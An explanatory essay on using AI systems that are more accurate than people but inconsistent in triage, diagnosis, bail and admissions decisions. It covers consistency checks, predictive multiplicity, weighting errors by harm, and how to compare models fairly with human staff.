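# Using AI decisions that are more accurate than people's but inconsistent

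## How a system can be more accurate than people and still contradict itself

AI systems now produce diagnoses, triage advice, forecasts and risk scores, and in a growing number of tests they are right more often than the people who do the same work. They can also contradict themselves, for example by giving conflicting assessments of one patient when someone describes the same symptoms in different words. Whoever runs the clinic, court service or admissions office then has to decide whether to use the system's answers unchanged, let staff overrule them, or have a person review some of the cases.

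Medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, provides an example. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked physicians and five large language models whether each patient could manage at home, whether the patient needed a visit, and whether the patient needed a test or referral. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered correctly 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. The researchers then had the messages rewritten in ways meant to preserve the medical content. One patient under treatment had reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing, and asked whether this was a side effect. The rewrite said "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. Physicians wanted the patient seen and tested on either wording. GPT-4o and three of the other models recommended both a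 visit and testing for the original message, but neither for the rewrite.

GPT-4o is only slightly more accurate than the physicians, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the majority of three physicians, regardless of what later happened to the patient. On the two collections of patient messages that were rewritten in a more vivid tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points and the physicians' by about five. Some rewrites may have changed the medical content of the messages, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average across changes to the tone and the patient's stated gender, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so the study compares groups of doctors and cannot show how often a single doctor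 would contradict herself.

### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is how often, or how closely, decisions match what turned out to be true or best. A set of answers is inconsistent when they cannot all be right, whatever the truth is. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) define this more generally in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Suppose that some inputs are related by P (two notes describe the same patient), and that whenever P holds, the true answers must be related by Q (they are the same). If the system's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong. People can conclude this without knowing the true answers, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which answer is wrong.

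Two different answers do not always conflict in this sense. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 short written cases and a four-level urgency scale, and its answer key accepts either of two levels for 24 of the cases. In those cases, a system can give one acceptable level today and the other tomorrow without making a mistake.

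In an invented example, a hundred patients each need a yes-or-no decision, and each patient has two equivalent descriptions. The system gets five patients wrong under the first description and five other patients wrong under the second, so it is right 95% of the time but contradicts itself about ten patients. A clinician who misjudges the same ten patients under both descriptions is right 90% of the time. She makes twice as many errors as the system, but they are harder to notice because she never contradicts herself.

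The newest models show something close to this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary questions in families of four near-variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly, while individual people, who saw one question from each family, answered 90.8% correctly. On average, those five models would be right on all sixteen tries at a family (four for each question) 85.8% of the time. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, that figure would be about 61%, so the failures must cluster on particular questions. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the benchmark includes only questions that at least one model had already failed. The people also did not have to answer sixteen times.

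A system can also be consistent but inaccurate. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a telephone-triage system in which a language model answers the questions in a nurses' guideline and a fixed rule bases the advice on the first "yes", starting from the most urgent level. The system matched the reference answer in 95% of 566 invented cases. Without the guideline, the same language model matched it in 47%, mostly because it advised more urgent care than the case called for, and repeated runs showed that these errors were systematic.

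At the other extreme, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (*Same Patient, Different Order*, 2026) tested two small open models as agents that placed orders in a simulated medical-record system. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, passed 18% of its runs at the more random of two settings. Over five runs on identical inputs, its orders differed in all 43 tasks in which it ordered anything, and in 28 of those they differed in a recorded value, a dose or the substance to be tested.

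| System | Accurate? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline system of Janiszewski and colleagues | Yes: 95% | Mostly: a fixed rule produces the advice |
| GPT-4o in the test by Gourabathina and colleagues | Yes: 91.7%, physicians 90.5% | No: advice shifts with the patient's tone |
| Language model without the guideline, also from Janiszewski and colleagues | No: 47% | Yes: the errors are systematic |
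| Llama-3.1-8B in the test by Bellibatlu and colleagues | No: 18% | No: orders change from run to run |

The first row includes "mostly" because a language model still answers the guideline's questions, and a different answer to one of them can change the advice.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

- Between repeated runs: the same note, submitted twice, brings advice to go to the emergency department and then advice to book an appointment.
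- Between equivalent descriptions: a complaint of painful swallowing leads to a recommended visit, and the same complaint with a hedging word does not.
- Between logically related questions: a forecasting system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage.
- Between equally accurate versions of the model: one version of an image classifier labels a scan healthy, and another version, right just as often overall, labels it diseased.

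Disagreement between equally accurate versions of a system is called predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defines it as the ability of a prediction problem to admit competing models with conflicting predictions. An institution normally installs only one version, so a patient or applicant will not discover the disagreement by asking again or rewording the question. Someone has to train a second model and compare its predictions with those of the first.

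### Why the answers disagree

Runs differ mainly because language models choose their words partly at random. The model scores every candidate for the next word or piece of a word, then draws one. A candidate's chance of being drawn is proportional to e^(z/T), where z is its score and T is a setting called temperature (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). If "emergency" scores one point above "appointment" and these are the only two candidates, the model writes "emergency" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and practically always near zero.

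Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change the rounding. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how the same prompt can get a different completion for this reason alone.

Overall scores can hide such variation almost completely. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 screened the same 1,131 records twice for a literature review. The two runs had nearly the same overall performance but differed on 94 records, or 8.3%. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, 29 were included in one run but not the other. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by running it five times on questions about hospital patients. The model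 gave the same set of answers all five times for between 30% and 75% of the questions, depending on the benchmark and on how it received its evidence. This is a strict test, since one changed diagnosis in a list counts as a difference.

Wording matters because the model receives only a text description of the patient. Every word goes into the calculation, including words like "likely" and "really", and no part of the program marks such words as medically irrelevant. When two answers have nearly equal scores, a small change in wording can reverse their order.

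How much this matters in practice varies widely. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) reports that diagnoses changed in 8.3% to 31.7% of cases after the researchers inserted repeated, irrelevant or paraphrased text. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found much less change after value-laden clinical cases were paraphrased for three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models departed from their usual decisions in fewer than 9% of trials, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 3% seen when the wording stayed the same. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) also reports high consistency, on questions about H5N1 bird flu.

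Despite these milder results, the strongest models can still contradict themselves. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. The model recommended emergency care every time when it could answer freely, and never when it had to pick one of four letters. Two Claude models got the case right every time in both formats. A test of one model with one phrasing is therefore weak evidence about other models or phrasings.

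A program can give contradictory answers to related questions because it computes each answer separately. If someone asks about the World Cup final and later, in a new session, about the group stage, the program calculates two probabilities without comparing them. The usual accuracy score does not compare them either, because it counts right answers one by one. Fluri and colleagues found cases where GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get worse in later years, which is impossible. Even chess engines that far outplay any human sometimes value equivalent positions very differently.

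Predictive multiplicity arises in training because many models can fit a finite set of examples about equally well, and chance decides which one a developer gets. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained medical image classifiers in sets of fifty copies that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. With two exceptions, no copy was distinguishable in accuracy from the best of its set. Yet the copies in one set, trained on blood cells, disagreed over 1.2% of the images, and those in another, trained on breast ultrasound, disagreed over half.

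Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) give a larger example in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* They built two admissions models for a selective American university, using the same features but slightly different historical data. The models were similarly accurate overall, but they placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Many of those differences may be only one step on a ten-point scale, but an applicant has no way of knowing which model produced the score.

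### Three policies

An institution with an accurate but inconsistent system can use the system's answer in every case. It can also let people override the system, or adopt case-by-case review, where the system's answer stands unless someone or something selects the case for a person to examine. The choice depends on how much more accurate the system is than people, what people know that the system does not, and how well anyone can identify the cases that need review.

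The argument for using the system's answers unchanged is that fewer people get a wrong one. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two attending physicians on 79 real cases from a Boston emergency department. Using the information available at triage, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the version published in *Science* in April 2026 covers 76 cases and reports 67.1% for the model and 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians. If gaps of that size carry over to the decisions in question, replacing the system's answer with a person's whenever it looks unstable could lead to more wrong answers.

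Overrides make sense when people have private information, meaning relevant facts that the system lacks. A nurse who sees a caller in person can notice something that the caller's written note left out. The admissions officers whom Lee and colleagues studied read essays and recommendation letters that the models did not capture. But people who are allowed to override a system may do so too often, because those who have seen an algorithm err tend to discount it even when it still outperforms them. This is known as algorithm aversion.

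Case-by-case review aims to have people check the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong. A failed consistency check shows that at least one answer is mistaken, and the check can be as simple as running the system a second time. The institution may then send the flagged case, the one that failed the check, to a person. Lockfisch and colleagues propose something similar for medical images, automating the diagnosis where copies of a model largely agree and referring the patient to an expert where they do not. The expert still has to catch the error, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's wrong output, makes that harder. All fifty copies also misclassified some images in the same way, so looking for disagreement between copies would not identify those images for review.

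## Checking that the model really is more accurate than people

Before an institution decides what to do about inconsistency, it should compare the model's accuracy with that of the people the model would replace or assist. Published results can justify a trial, but they usually come from other patients, other staff and a simpler task. A fair comparison gives the model and the people the same cases and information. The people should be those who would otherwise decide, working with their usual tools. The comparison should weight errors by the harm they do, and the final test should take place under the conditions in which the institution will use the model.

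### The record since 1954

The idea that a formula can beat an expert is much older than language models. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing how well clinicians and simple statistical rules predicted outcomes such as success in training or reoffending. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%.

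A statistical rule always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so the methods in this older evidence were more consistent than the clinicians as well as more accurate. The evidence on language models is newer and more mixed. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no detectable difference between generative AI and physicians overall. The AI did worse than expert physicians, and 76% of the studies had a high risk of bias.

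The emergency-department study by Brodeur and colleagues has one of the better designs. Two other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the o1 model. When asked to guess, both graders answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time. The model and the two physicians it competed with gave their diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. The preprint reports how often each gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

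| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Evaluation by the emergency physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead over the better physician shrinks from 11.4 points at triage to 3.8 at admission, so a hospital that wants help with admissions should expect less from it. The lead at triage is only nine of the 79 patients, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many cases only one of the two got right. If the model alone was right on 20 and the physician alone on 11 (invented numbers that give the same gap), two equally good diagnosticians would differ by at least that much by chance about 15% of the time.

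Brodeur and colleagues point out that the experiment scored diagnoses, whereas emergency staff mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* adds that clinicians also rely on imaging and on examining the patient, which current systems have difficulty with.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which the company's researchers described in *Science* in October 2026, has to gather its own information. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it simulates a panel of clinical experts, choosing what to ask, ordering tests, and revising its working diagnosis as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases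 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians.

The patients in this test are simulated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the benchmark in which a second language model holds the case file and reveals findings on request. A real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand a question. The test also compared the system with individual physicians, although a hospital would normally bring in specialists for such hard cases. It did not measure the quality of treatment or what happened to patients. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system themselves.

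### The same cases and the same information

The test cases should come from the institution's own recent work, with each type of case as common as it is in practice. Journals publish cases because they are unusual, so a lead of 47 points on them is weak evidence about an ordinary clinic. A model's training data may also include published cases. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this on 143 journal cases and found that an early version of o1 listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of those published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published afterwards. That difference could easily have been due to chance, but an institution can avoid the problem by using recent cases that have never been public.

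Giving the model and people the same information is harder, because people usually see more than the file contains. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, separates what a judge knows into three parts. Some facts are on record and available to both judge and algorithm, such as age and prior convictions. Others are informative but unrecorded, such as an expression of remorse. The rest is noise, including the judge's fatigue and a defendant's demeanor when it has little to do with the risk.

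It makes sense to compare the model with people twice. In the first comparison, people see only the file that the model sees, which shows who makes better use of the same facts. In the second, they also meet the patient or defendant as usual, which shows who would decide better in practice. If the model is more accurate only in the first, people have useful information that the model lacks. If people do worse after the meeting than with the file alone, their impressions from it are misleading them.

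### The people who would actually decide

The result can depend as much on which people the model is compared with as on which model is tested. On the *New England Journal* cases, MAI-DxO was nearly four times as accurate as physicians without textbooks or online references, who scored 22%. It was a little over twice as accurate as physicians who could look things up, which is the relevant comparison for any clinic where doctors have internet access.

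A model's lead also depends on the skill of the people it is compared with. Nkansah and colleagues compared Doctorina, a commercial diagnostic system, with eight Polish physicians on 150 invented primary-care consultations. Doctorina's first-choice diagnosis matched the reference in 82% of cases and the physicians' in 57%. Its lead over individual physicians ranged from 6.7 to 46.7 points. Each physician saw only about thirty cases, so chance explains some of that spread, but a clinic whose doctors resemble the best of the eight would gain far less than the overall 25 points. The study is also the vendor's own, which is another reason for a buyer to repeat the test with its own staff.

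### Weighing errors by harm

Counting errors is misleading when some do much more harm than others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 callers need emergency care. A model misses 10 of them and sends in 40 people who could have stayed at home, so it makes 50 errors and is right 95% of the time. A nurse misses 5 and sends in 95 unnecessarily, so she makes 100 errors and is right 90% of the time. If a missed emergency does as much harm as 20 needless visits, the model's errors do as much harm as 240 needless visits (10 × 20 + 40) and the nurse's as much as 195 (5 × 20 + 95). The nurse is the better choice whenever a missed emergency does more harm than 11 needless visits.

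In this example, a program that told every caller to stay at home would also be right 95% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about courts: if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a tool that never predicts a new offense is more than 95% accurate. They also stress that the threshold for calling someone high-risk is a value judgment. The institution should set the weights before it sees the results, because otherwise people may choose weights that favor the answer they already wanted.

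A poor weighted score may not rule out the model. If the model produces a probability, the institution can lower the threshold for sending callers in until the model misses only as many emergencies as the nurse does, then compare the two again.

Medical studies seldom weight errors this way, but some report results that bear on harm. Brodeur and colleagues found that on a set of teaching cases, the early version of o1 earned a perfect score for its written reasoning 78 times out of 80, against 28 out of 80 for attending physicians. It did not list a significantly larger share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those that are dangerous to overlook, than the physicians did, but with only 18 usable cases this comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Nkansah and colleagues found 23 cases in which Doctorina named the right condition but reviewers rated its tests or its treatment as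 less than good.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Measuring accuracy also requires a record of what was true, and past decisions often determine which facts anyone records. A court learns whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if a judge releases that person. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also occurs in hospitals. If a doctor sends a patient home without a scan, the patient has no recorded tumor, whether or not there is one.

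Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them fail to appear in court. An algorithm would also have released 60. The judge released 50 of these people, and 7 of them failed to appear. The judge jailed the other 10, so nobody knows whether they would have appeared. Between 7 and 17 of the algorithm's 60 would therefore have failed to appear, compared with 12 of the judge's 60.

If the ten would have behaved like the fifty, of whom 14% failed to appear, the algorithm's total is about 8 missed hearings and it looks clearly better. But the judge may have jailed those ten for a reason missing from the file, such as a remark about leaving the state. If 8 of the ten would have missed their hearings, the total is 15 and the algorithm is worse.

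Researchers can narrow the range when a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. They can use the more lenient judges' releases to estimate how some of the people jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues used such differences between judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), and estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to a quarter without jailing more people.

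A randomized trial needs fewer assumptions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed interim data from one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release arrestees without a deposit or require cash bail. In half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that uses age and criminal history. Because the cases were assigned at random, the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases ten more such people when the score is available, ten fewer must face unnecessary bail, so the researchers can measure the change in both kinds of error without knowing how everyone would have behaved. They found no significant improvement when the judge saw the score.

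The score never decided a case by itself, so its accuracy alone can only be estimated within a range. That range is still informative because the score generally recommended cash bail more often than the judge required it. In the 943 cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, the judge released 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail, and required cash bail from 89 for whom it recommended release. Most disagreements were therefore over people the judge released, whose later behavior is on record. Even under the assumptions most favorable to the score, following it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. The score also made significantly more errors overall than the judge in predicting new violent crime.

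Ben-Michael and colleagues then varied the relative weight of the two errors. For violent crime, the judge was the better choice whenever an unnecessary bail order counted at least 0.35 times as much as a release that ended in an offense. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below those thresholds the results were inconclusive, and they did not favor the score at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

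Replacing the judge with Llama 3, an open language model, also led to more unnecessary bail and more errors overall. Llama 3 received only the facts that go into the risk score. Current models are much stronger than Llama 3, which dates from 2024, but with the same facts they would still lack whatever else the judge learned in the courtroom. The trial covers only one county, and the interim data include only about 40% of its cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the wider evidence comparing algorithms with judges as mixed, so a court has good reason to run its own trial before relying on results from elsewhere.

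### Testing under conditions of use

A model that is more accurate than people on the institution's own files may lose that advantage when ordinary people use it. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a randomized trial with nearly 1,300 members of the public. Each participant read a scenario written by doctors, such as a young man's severe headache after a night out, then tried to name the likely condition and decide where to seek help. Some used a language model, while a control group used their usual sources, such as web searches or their own judgment. The models did well in standard tests without human users, but the people who used them made no better decisions than the control group.

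The researchers found that participants often didn't know which details to give the model, that slight changes in a question could produce very different answers, and that users struggled to tell the models' good advice from the bad. Inconsistency is therefore one reason the models' knowledge didn't reach the users, although it is unclear from the university's account how much of the shortfall it explains. Participants also worked from a written scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or worse.

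A clinic should therefore test the whole arrangement. If receptionists will type in what callers tell them, receptionists should do the typing in the trial, with real callers and the usual time pressure. At first the model can run alongside the existing service while staff make every decision without seeing its advice. This shows whether the model still does well on the information it receives. Finding out how staff respond to its recommendations needs a separate trial.

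### How consistent are the people?

People contradict themselves too, so a model's inconsistency is a reason to prefer people only if they do better on the same test. The most direct evidence of how consistent people are comes from asking one expert the same question twice. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 examiners pairs of prints they had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive", which withdraws the earlier answer without directly contradicting it.

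Disagreement between experts is often much larger. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* asked 25 physicians to choose between two medically reasonable options in each of 50 ethically difficult cases. In 24 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes. The physicians' agreement had a kappa of 0.244, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same study asked each of 12 language models about every case ten times. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases.

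We can't conclude that the models are more consistent than physicians, because no physician answered the same case twice. The triage study by Gourabathina and colleagues has the same limitation. If 70% of a panel favor surgery and 30% oppose it, two physicians picked at random will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even if each physician would always give the same answer. Repeated runs of one model should be compared with repeated answers from one physician, and disagreement among physicians with disagreement among different models. The cases were also chosen because both options are defensible, so two physicians who choose differently may both be reasonable.

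Disagreement between staff still matters in a clinic where patients see whoever is on duty, because two patients with the same complaint may get different advice. Replacing the staff with one model could remove that difference, but it would also apply a single set of priorities to every patient, including any mistaken ones.

Experts may also give inconsistent answers within one assessment. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) asked 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to assess fictional people with conditions such as autism. Participants rated how well each person functioned, then said whether the person needed constant or long-term care. The researchers found no significant relationship between the ratings and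 the care decisions among either the experts or the models, although one would expect lower ratings to go with more decisions to grant care.

This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than a reversed answer. The samples were small enough that a real relationship could have gone undetected, and a person with an average rating might still need daily help for a specific reason. Some of the variation came from different readings of the rules. Physicians granted care in 3.7 of ten cases on average and psychologists in 5.4, although the two groups rated functioning similarly. In interviews, most physicians took "basic life needs" to mean bodily needs and self-care, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs. An institution that finds such a split should clarify the rule before it blames the staff or the model.

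To compare people and a model directly, an institution can slip reworded copies of earlier cases into each clinician's ordinary workload and give the model the same pairs. Clinicians should see the two versions several weeks apart, since they may repeat their earlier answer if they recognize the case. The flip rate, the share of pairs that receive different answers, then means the same thing for both. The institution should also measure accuracy on both versions, because a model can keep its average lead while getting different cases wrong each time. When Nkansah and colleagues ran Doctorina twice, it beat the physicians by 25.0 points in one run and 23.7 in the other. But in 17 of the 143 cases where both runs produced a usable diagnosis, one run was right and the other wrong.

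## Testing the model for inconsistency

An institution can test a model for inconsistency without knowing the correct answers, which it would need to test accuracy. It asks the model related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be right, so it can run thousands of checks before it learns any patient's outcome.

Fluri and colleagues write every check in the same form. If a model f receives the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, it is consistent when, for all inputs,

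P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here P is a relation between the inputs that a person can verify, and Q is the relation that must then hold between the true answers. The answers don't have to be equal. For example, if P is "the second patient is like the first but has less oxygen in the blood", Q is "the second case is at least as urgent". A single violation proves that the model made an error, but a model that passes can still be wrong. It satisfies Q if it underrates both patients equally, and it may fail on the next pair.

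### Six checks

These checks are ordered roughly from least to most work. Most of the work is in making sure that P holds, since rerunning the model takes little.

- Repeat the question. A note about a 58-year-old with chest tightness goes in twice, and the model recommends the emergency department once and an appointment next week the other time.
- Reword it. "I get out of breath on the stairs" becomes "climbing stairs leaves me breathless", and the model no longer recommends a heart test.
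- Reorder it. One note lists headache, fever and a stiff neck, another lists the stiff neck first, and the model suspects meningitis in only one of them.
- Change an irrelevant detail. Two patients have the same cut on a finger, one a man and the other a woman, and the model recommends stitches only for the man.
- Change a detail that should move the answer one way only. A pneumonia patient's oxygen saturation drops from 95% to 88% with everything else unchanged, and the model rates the case as less urgent.
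- Compare related probabilities. The model gives a patient a 12% chance of returning to hospital within 7 days and a 9% chance of returning within 30.

Repeats also show how much of the inconsistency found by the other checks could be due to randomness. Suppose a model answers "emergency" to a note in 90% of runs and "appointment" in the rest. Two runs on the same note will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so if a reworded note also gets a different answer 18% of the time, the wording may have had no effect. Testers can separate the effect of wording from randomness by running each version several times and comparing how often each answer appears. When Fluri and colleagues asked a forecasting model the same question four times instead of rewording it, randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large contradictions they had found.

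There is less evidence on reordering. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 2,400 hospital cases in which reordering the information changed the performance of Llama 2 models, which date from 2023, by 5% to 18%.

A one-way check takes more medical judgment. Adding a fever to a case makes pneumonia more likely but may make a blood clot less likely, so whoever writes the check must decide which answer should move and in which direction. Fluri and colleagues used criminal records, where the direction is clearer. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with ten altered records for each. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model denied bail on the real record but changed that decision when the record was worse.

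### What the checks found in a superhuman chess engine

Chess is well suited to such checks because its rules determine which positions are equivalent and the best programs play far better than any human. Fluri and colleagues tested one of these programs, Leela Chess Zero, which scores a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. The table shows the share of positions for which two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

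| Check | Positions | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board with no pawns and no castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move that the engine recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela is consistent most of the time, but it failed on 0.6% of the 200,000 boards, or about 1,200. That row is the worst partly because the researchers rotated or reflected each board seven times and kept the largest difference, so each board had seven chances to fail. Some of the failures would have lost games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once the rook had moved, Leela's estimate fell to zero because White could then checkmate.

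Letting the engine search longer reduced its inconsistency, but slowly. In the main tests, Leela examined 400 nodes, or possible continuations, before scoring a position. Examining eight times as many cut failures on the recommended-move check by a factor of 3 for differences above 0.05 and about 6.6 for those above 0.25.

Rare failures are easy to miss in a small test. If a hospital's system gives contradictory answers on 0.6% of pairs and the hospital tests 100 pairs, it has about a 55% chance of seeing no failures. With 500 pairs, that chance drops to about 5%.

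Testers can also search for failures deliberately. Fluri and colleagues started with 1,000 random boards and kept those whose score changed most when they rotated the board 180 degrees. They then mixed and altered these boards, and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. Compared with random sampling of the same number of boards, the search found fewer differences above 0.05 (on 8.9% of boards against 15.0%) but more severe differences, those above 0.75 (0.09% against 0.01%). Two further runs of the search found these severe differences on 0.2% and 0.08% of boards.

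The same approach worked on text. Fluri and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a court case involved a human-rights violation. Rewording a random fact in the case seldom changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the classifier weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. A directed search like this shows how bad the failures can get, but its failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary cases, so an institution also needs a random sample.

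The test cases also have to resemble real ones. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study of Stockfish, another superhuman engine. That study had used many artificial positions and let the engine look only ten half-moves ahead. Four strong players told the researchers that this was too few for any purpose. Martin and colleagues found the same contradictions under the same conditions. But when they used 21,000 positions from real online games and searched twice as deep, reflecting the board produced a contradiction in only 3.4% of cases on average across a range of tolerances. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the contradictions always disappeared beyond some search depth.

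Martin and colleagues traced most of the discrepancies to the order in which Stockfish considers the legal moves, and concluded that this is a feature of how it searches, not a bug. The distinction matters to the engine's programmers, but someone who stops the search early still gets at least one wrong score. Artificial positions can't explain all of Leela's failures, since three of the four checks used positions from master games. A clinic should therefore test the model on the clinic's own notes, with the settings it will use.

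### How large is a contradiction between probabilities?

Unlike yes-or-no answers, probabilities rarely match exactly. A model that gives 48% on one run and 50% on the next is still usable, so testers need to measure how large a contradiction is. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) does this by treating the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculating the largest guaranteed profit, or arbitrage, that a trader could make.

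Suppose that the model gives probability p to an event and q to the event not happening. The two should add up to 1. The guaranteed profit, in dollars, is

V(p, q) = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

When q = 1 − p, the expression in the outer brackets equals p + (1 − p) = 1, its logarithm is zero, and there is nothing to gain. Now suppose that a model gives a 50% chance that a patient has sepsis and, asked separately, a 60% chance that the patient doesn't. Then

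V(0.5, 0.6) = −2 ln(√0.20 + √0.30) = −2 ln(0.9949) ≈ 0.01

If it gives 60% to both, the contradiction is twice as large in percentage points but about four times as large on this measure:

V(0.6, 0.6) = −2 ln(√0.24 + √0.24) = −2 ln(0.9798) ≈ 0.04

In the type of market that Paleka and colleagues assume, a trader who moves a price from a to b receives ln(b/a) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) dollars if it doesn't. Here the trader moves the prices of both statements about sepsis from 60% to 50%, and exactly one of the statements is true. The trader loses 18 cents on that one, since ln(0.5/0.6) is about −0.18, and gains 22 cents on the other, since ln(0.5/0.4) is about 0.22. The net gain is four cents.

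Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit reaches 0.01, which corresponds to the 50% and 60% in the first example. The measure is stricter for probabilities near 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives a patient an 89% chance of survival and a 1% chance of death. These add up to 90%, which is as far from 100% as the 110% in the first example, but V is about 0.057. The larger value makes sense because the first answer implies an 11% risk of death and the second a 1% risk, and a doctor might treat patients with those risks very differently.

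Every violation is measured in the same unit, so testers can add up the results of different checks. Paleka and colleagues use ten checks, including one that tests whether the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A equals the probability of both A and B. In their tests, forecasters with lower violation totals tended to be more accurate.

Checks that involve several probabilities tend to expose more inconsistency. When Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4, it contradicted itself badly on 10.9% of questions paired with their negations, but on 58.8% of the sets that tested Bayes' rule. Under that rule, a patient's chance of flu times the chance of fever given flu must equal the chance of fever times the chance of flu given fever. GPT-4 is from 2023, so these rates are out of date, but a model that passes the easy checks may still fail the harder ones.

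### Being right every time

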